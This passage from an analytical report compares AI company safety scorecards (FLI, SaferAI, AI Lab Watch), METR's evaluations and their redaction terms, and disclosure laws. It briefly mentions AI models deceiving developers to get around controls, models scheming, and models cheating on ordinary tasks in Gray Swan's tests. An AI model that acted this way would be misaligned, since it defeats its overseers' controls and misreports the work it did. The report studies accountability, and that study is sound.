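METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation or from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it depends on the companies in other ways. METR says on its home page that the developers it has worked with have also provided access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. During the November assessment, one member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A question about financial ties might not have revealed the job offer or the risk that METR could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, but METR disclosed both itself.

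The companies chose METR, agreed on the scope of its work, and could narrow that scope later. Partway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion, so the cancellation isn't evidence of a bad result, but the public still doesn't know how the computing power was divided.

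The right to publish has varied a good deal, even for the same reviewer:

| METR's work | Date in 2026 | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | 26 August | OpenAI redacted some information; METR says it marked any redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| Test of Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Anthropic could review and edit the summary |
| Review of the misalignment section | 20 October | Anthropic could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
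| Assessment of research acceleration | 5 November | Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and redacted most of the key evidence |
| Work by the team now inside Anthropic | Announced 15 October | Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require only certain redactions |

If a developer can veto the publication of reviews, readers see only the ones it allowed. They can't tell whether an unfavourable review exists, even if the developer never uses its veto openly.

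The last row describes a new arrangement. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team much the same access as employees. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are clearly better for readers than those for the November assessment, though a category like model architecture could still cover a lot of important evidence.

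Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

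The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Closeness is also a concern, but METR published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. Those findings are better evidence of METR's independence than its funding is, although Anthropic let METR publish them.

### What companies have to disclose

Anthropic's policy requires regular review of its procedures, but it requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in certain circumstances. The METR team's access comes from a separate commitment. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

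California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more disclosure but no independent audit. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Large developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

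The definition of such an incident is narrow. Most of its categories require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies, and getting past a paywall almost certainly doesn't. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a company could comply fully with the reporting rules without giving a rater anything to grade.

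The EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks for more outside testing. Fortune (2026) explains that developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" must give external evaluators free access to test them. Exceptions apply, for instance, when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These reports don't automatically become public either.

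A company's published incident count may rise for reasons that have little to do with the law. Readers can check whether the company released the information itself, an outside investigator found it, or a journalist or court case forced its release.

### Proposals for levels of assurance

A company can currently describe anything from ten days of testing to eleven weeks of interviews as independent evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage wrote with more than 30 other researchers, proposes a scale to tell them apart. It defines an audit as a process in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification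 that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors.

Brundage launched the proposal in January alongside a new nonprofit, AVERI. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says these employees want more accountability.

METR's test of Mythos 5.1 would probably be near the bottom of the AAL scale, if it counted as an audit at all, because METR relied heavily on what Anthropic told it. The November assessment went much deeper but was still far below AAL-4. METR had to trust the data it was given, and it has said that its practices in an earlier review would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

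Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature because there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She would rather see the evidence published so that other researchers can debate it and standards can develop.

Her objection is convincing for claims such as "catastrophic risk is low", because an auditor would mostly be adding another opinion. It applies less to plain facts, because an auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved a release, or how much computing power it devoted to safety. An assurance level would be useful for these factual claims. For claims about risk, a rater should give more credit for published evidence than for a certificate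 at any assurance level.

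## Weighing scorecards that disagree

Raters sometimes rank the same two companies in opposite orders. Stelling and colleagues, scoring safety frameworks for SaferAI, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5% in its version of 13 July 2025. Stelling and colleagues quote AI Lab Watch's score for Google DeepMind as 20%, probably from a different date. FLI's reviewers have put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta in every edition, by 0.98 points in December 2025 and 0.69 in July 2026.

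Averaging the three would produce a number that describes nothing in particular. It is more useful to look at what each rater counted.

### Why Meta beat Google DeepMind at SaferAI

According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework included explicit risk modelling and more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

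A small change in weighting would reverse Meta's one-point lead. Meta was ahead on three of SaferAI's four dimensions, but Google DeepMind was seven points ahead on risk treatment, which covers the protections themselves. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.2% to 21.1%.

AI Lab Watch covers much more than frameworks. The table multiplies each difference between the two companies by the weight of its category.

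| AI Lab Watch category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preventing scheming (a model faking good behaviour to gain power) | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
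| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |

Risk assessment and safety research account for 70% of the gap. Both categories mostly reward what a company has done, such as running tests and publishing papers. SaferAI gives credit for that work only if the company's framework commits to it.

Most of the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind in FLI's overall scores also comes from the five domains other than Safety Frameworks. In December 2025, Meta scored 1.62 in Safety Frameworks and Google DeepMind got a C+ (2.30 to 2.69). That difference accounts for only 12% to 18% of the overall gap.

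### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had the same trouble with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies that sell such ratings and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope** (38%): the agencies rate different things. One may include lobbying and another leave it out.
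- **Measurement** (56%): the agencies rate the same thing with different evidence. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases.
- **Weight** (6%): the agencies disagree about how much each thing matters.

In the Meta case, scope seems to matter most, because most of Google DeepMind's lead at both FLI and AI Lab Watch comes from things SaferAI leaves out.

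Raters can also score the same documents differently. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers and SaferAI's researchers were probably reading the same versions of Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks, under the same four headings. Yet the reviewers graded Google DeepMind a full letter higher, while the researchers scored Meta slightly higher. In July 2025, the institute had given both companies a D+ for their frameworks.

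Category weights hardly affect AI Lab Watch's result. If all seven categories counted equally, Google DeepMind would score 20% and Meta 4%. Weights matter in SaferAI's ratings only because the two companies are almost tied there.

Three raters and two companies are too few to estimate what share of the disagreement each cause explains, but telling the causes apart is still useful. If raters disagree about scope, a reader can choose the one that covers their question. If they disagree about measurement, somebody has to read the underlying evidence. If they disagree about weights, a reader can recalculate the scores in a spreadsheet in a few minutes, provided the rater publishes the component scores.

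Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect," in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher in individual categories. FLI's panel could have the same problem, since a reviewer who admires Google DeepMind's research may read its framework more generously. Nobody outside FLI can check for this, because the individual grades are confidential. SaferAI's checklists and published quotes leave less room for the effect.

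Percentages can also suggest more precision than the judgements behind them have. When Stein-Perlman announced his redesigned site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. The site describes its scores and weights as largely judgement calls, and Stein-Perlman endorses "the words more than the numbers", although he thinks the numbers are much better than nothing. The 16-point gap therefore has no clear meaning as a quantity. Meta's scores of 2% or less in six of the seven categories are easier to interpret, because a reader can click on each category and see what was missing.

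Test results for models can differ even more from company grades. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* grades models on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and socially harmful requests. DeepSeek V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both got a B with 73 points, although FLI failed DeepSeek as a company and gave Google DeepMind a C. A model can give good answers about human rights even if its developer has no safety framework. EuroSafeAI calls its scores preliminary, and the date on its page also needs checking, because the last update is listed as the first quarter of 2026 but the page includes DeepSeek's V4 models, which FLI says came out after 11 April.

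### How closely do SaferAI and FLI agree?

Five developers appear in both SaferAI's paper and FLI's last two editions. Spearman's rank correlation is a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. It runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. The ranks below are among these five companies only.

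| Company | SaferAI | FLI, December 2025 | d² | FLI, July 2026 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 | | 2 |

With five companies, n(n² − 1) is 120, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7 with the December edition and 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 with the July edition.

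Both figures could arise by chance, because five companies can be ranked in only 120 orders. Of these, 14 would give a correlation of 0.7 or more, so two raters who ranked at random would agree that well about one time in nine. They would reach 0.9 about one time in 24.

Even this comparison overstates how much SaferAI and FLI agree. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, which keeps the correlation at 0.6 or higher however they rank the other three developers. If one of them ranked those three at random, the correlation would average 0.8. The actual figures are 0.7 and 0.9, so there is little evidence that the two raters agree on the order of the other three.

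The rise from 0.7 to 0.9 doesn't show that the raters are converging either. SaferAI's ranks are the same in both calculations, and the correlation rose because Meta and xAI, which had been almost level in December, swapped places in FLI's ranking. SaferAI's paper also scored frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had revised or added to by July, so the higher figure comes from the less suitable comparison.

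AI Lab Watch correlates at 0.7 with SaferAI and at 0.8 with FLI's December edition. It ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI, mainly because it gives Google DeepMind more credit for safety research and for planning, where OpenAI scored zero.

### When agreement counts for less

Two raters who reach the same conclusion from separate evidence are more convincing than one, but the main AI scorecards share much of their evidence.

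SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) its underlying evidence on safety frameworks, and FLI built that domain around SaferAI's four headings. If SaferAI's researchers had overlooked a clause in Meta's framework, FLI's reviewers might easily have missed it too. FLI also uses AI Lab Watch's research list and model tests from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety. A reader who treats a company's poor results in the Center for AI Safety's tests and in FLI's Current Harms domain as separate evidence may be counting some of the same results twice.

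There is borrowing in other directions too. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for their finding that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, so a reader who finds the claim in both places has only one source for it.

If two equally accurate raters make errors with a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of 2/(1 + r) independent raters. At r = 0.8, the two are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent raters. Nobody has measured r for SaferAI and FLI. It is probably well below 0.8 for the overall grades, since five of FLI's six domains don't rely on SaferAI, but it could be high for frameworks alone.

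However, disagreement between scorecards is more informative when the scorers share evidence. FLI left all the scoring to its reviewers, who had SaferAI's material and still preferred Google DeepMind's framework to Meta's. That difference is more likely to come from judgement than from missing documents.

Raters that score a developer from the same system card will all miss an embarrassing test result that the card omits, so their agreement will not be evidence on that point.

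### What each rater has to gain

FLI campaigns for stricter rules on AI, and low grades help its case. After the Winter 2025 edition, Fortune (2025) reported that FLI's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, blamed a lack of regulation for companies putting competition ahead of safety. He may be right, but the grades aren't a test of that explanation. In July 2026 FLI remarked on the "European dissonance" of Mistral coming last although the European Union leads on AI regulation, but one company is weak evidence for or against Tegmark's explanation.

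Some of FLI's indicators reward agreement with its politics. One of the ten in Information Sharing is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement FLI organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another covers a company's stance on AI safety regulation. If reviewers weighted all ten evenly, going from an F to an A+ on both would raise a company's overall score by 0.14, which is more than the gap between several pairs of companies ranked next to each other. However, a company that opposes safety rules arguably deserves to lose some points for it.

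The reviewers are independent in that the Future of Life Institute doesn't tell them what to grade, but it does choose them. It says it looked for expertise and an absence of conflicts of interest. At least two of the seven, Sneha Revanur and David Krueger, founded advocacy groups. Reviewers who think AI is dangerous will probably grade every developer harshly, which affects the overall level of the grades more than the developers' ranking.

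Readers need to be more cautious with FLI's publicity than with its tables. FLI announced the Summer 2025 edition under the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Google DeepMind fell behind because OpenAI's score rose more than its own, not because its own score fell.

SaferAI's clearest conflict of interest is that it helped write G42's framework. G42 scored 24%, third among the twelve companies and ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. A company advised by the people who wrote the criteria will tend to meet them, even without favouritism. The conflict also affects SaferAI's argument that companies could reach 54% by copying one another's best provisions, since SaferAI may have drafted some of those provisions itself.

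Testing firms have customers and partners, and partners can influence a result by choosing what is tested, even if they take no part in the scoring. Artificial Analysis launched its safety index alongside a list of risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, both of which make AI models, and with support from 24 other organisations. The index concentrates on the harms that the industry partners identified as most concerning. Deception and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, are on the list of risks but not yet in the index. There is no sign that the partners left them out to protect their own models.

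Gray Swan is one of those 24 organisations, so its tracker and Artificial Analysis' index aren't entirely separate. Its changelog for 2 December includes a result for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently the firm's own protection product. Nemotron had been the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest. A firm that sells protection has an interest in showing that unprotected models are weak, so readers should treat a result for its own product much as they would a developer's result for its own model.

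Disclosure makes such interests easier to judge. For example, Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees, with nothing from the companies themselves. A reader may still worry about a favourable Transluce report on Anthropic, but can take the size of those donations into account.

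Developers have the most obvious interest in the results, because they grade their own models in their system cards. An unfavorable finding about a developer is usually stronger evidence when it comes from the developer itself than from a campaigner, but a developer's favorable findings about itself need more support.

### Objections to FLI's index

FLI's index gets the most attention and therefore the most complaints.

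Mistral is partly right to complain that FLI penalises open-weight models. One of the nine Current Harms indicators covers whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But if reviewers weighted the nine evenly and raised Mistral from an F to an A+ on this one, its overall score would rise only from 0.33 to 0.41, still behind DeepSeek's 0.47. Benchmark results for models without filters might also lower Mistral's score. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

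Semafor reported that Google DeepMind responded to SaferAI by saying that outside ratings miss some of its safety work. This is true of SaferAI's ratings, which leave that work out on purpose. It is a weaker defence against FLI, which counts research and still gives the company only a C. When Euronews (2025) asked about FLI's Winter 2025 grades, a Google DeepMind spokesperson described a "rigorous, science-led approach to AI safety" and pointed to the company's framework, but did not address the criticism that the company pays its outside evaluators. xAI responded to reporters about the same edition with "Legacy media lies", which was apparently an automated reply.

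Another objection is that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) judges Chinese companies by Western habits. American developers publish voluntary policies, while Chinese ones operate under detailed state rules and may see less reason to write their own. FLI has tried to address this by including a summary of Chinese regulation in the grading sheets. It still recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek publish full frameworks, and reviewers called deferring entirely to the government "complete passivity". This position seems reasonable for catastrophic risks that the rules don't cover, but it would be less so for a risk that a Chinese law already handles well.

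FLI's reviewers also seem to have applied the new Military Use of AI indicator unevenly, so Anthropic may have lost points for something its competitors also do. The indicator is supposed to cover all nine companies, but the report says that reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. xAI is committed to military deployment "without ideological constraints", though its F in Current Harms left little room for a further penalty. The panel could still have discussed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have all dropped earlier bans on military work.

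FLI concedes that its focus on practices outsiders can observe may undervalue safety culture, and that reviewers' backgrounds influence their grades. It defends letting reviewers set their own weights on the grounds that their knowledge of their subjects is a better guide than a fixed formula. That is a sensible reason to use experts, but it means readers can't tell whether a disagreement is about weights or facts. By contrast, anyone can check SaferAI's arithmetic, but its fixed checklist gives no credit for a good idea that isn't on it.

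### Which source to use for which question

| Kind of source | Good evidence for | What it cannot show | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (FLI) | Large differences in how companies behave and what they disclose | Whether a particular model is safe; the meaning of small changes | Weeks for anything about models; a year or so for governance |
| Framework ratings (SaferAI) | What a company has promised, clause by clause | Whether it keeps its promises | Out of date once the company rewrites the text |
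| One person's tracker (AI Lab Watch) | An informed view, with links to the facts | What companies have done since September 2025 | Quickly once its author stops |
| Transparency scores (Foundation Model Transparency Index) | What companies tell the public | Whether the practices they describe are any good | About a year |
| Outside tests of models (Artificial Analysis, Gray Swan, EuroSafeAI) | How one version behaved on one set of tests | How the company behaves; how the model acts with other filters | Until the next release or change of safeguards |
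| System cards | Tests that need inside access; problems the developer admits | What the developer left out | Until the next release |
| Outside reviews and investigations | Particular events and claims | Anything outside the agreed scope | Slowly for past events; quickly for judgements about risk |
| News reports | That something happened, and how a company responded | The size of a change, unless the reporter checked it | Until the next edition or correction |

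Stein-Perlman has said he may return to AI Lab Watch or hand it to somebody else, so its row could change.

**A buyer choosing a model** should start with tests of the exact version on offer. Suppose a company is choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon as an agent to write software. FLI gave both developers a C, so its grades don't help the company choose. In Gray Swan's tests, Astra cheated on ordinary tasks about a tenth as often as Neon, which could matter in daily use. The buyer should then run a few dozen of its own tasks with its own filters and permissions, because Gray Swan's scenarios may differ from its own work. As eWeek pointed out, FLI's scores don't certify how models perform in production. They are more useful for a multiyear contract, when the buyer also depends on the developer to report incidents and keep its safeguards working.

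**A policymaker** usually needs to know what companies fail to do when no law requires it, and scores on individual criteria show this better than any total. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks had nothing on internal audit, and that only Anthropic's described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. These findings don't depend on how the criteria are weighted, and an official can check them by reading the frameworks.

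The best provisions also give a rough idea of which rules companies could follow soon. A company that copied the best existing governance provisions would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so companies could adopt many such rules now. Copying the best provisions on risk analysis would earn only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. No developer has yet worked out how to give a precise figure, so none could yet comply with a law that required one. Some of the best governance provisions are G42's, so a second opinion on them from someone other than SaferAI would be wise.

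**A journalist** needs to describe the rater as carefully as the result. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) called FLI a "think tank", which is accurate enough but leaves out that FLI campaigns for regulation. The top grade is harder to report accurately. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) began by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. It would be duller but more accurate to write that Anthropic got the highest of nine grades, a C+, from a panel chosen by a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

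A journalist writing about a change in a company's safety rating should report the scores as well as the ranks, and ask the company what it did differently. If a second scorecard seems to confirm the story, the journalist should ask both raters whether they used the same evidence.
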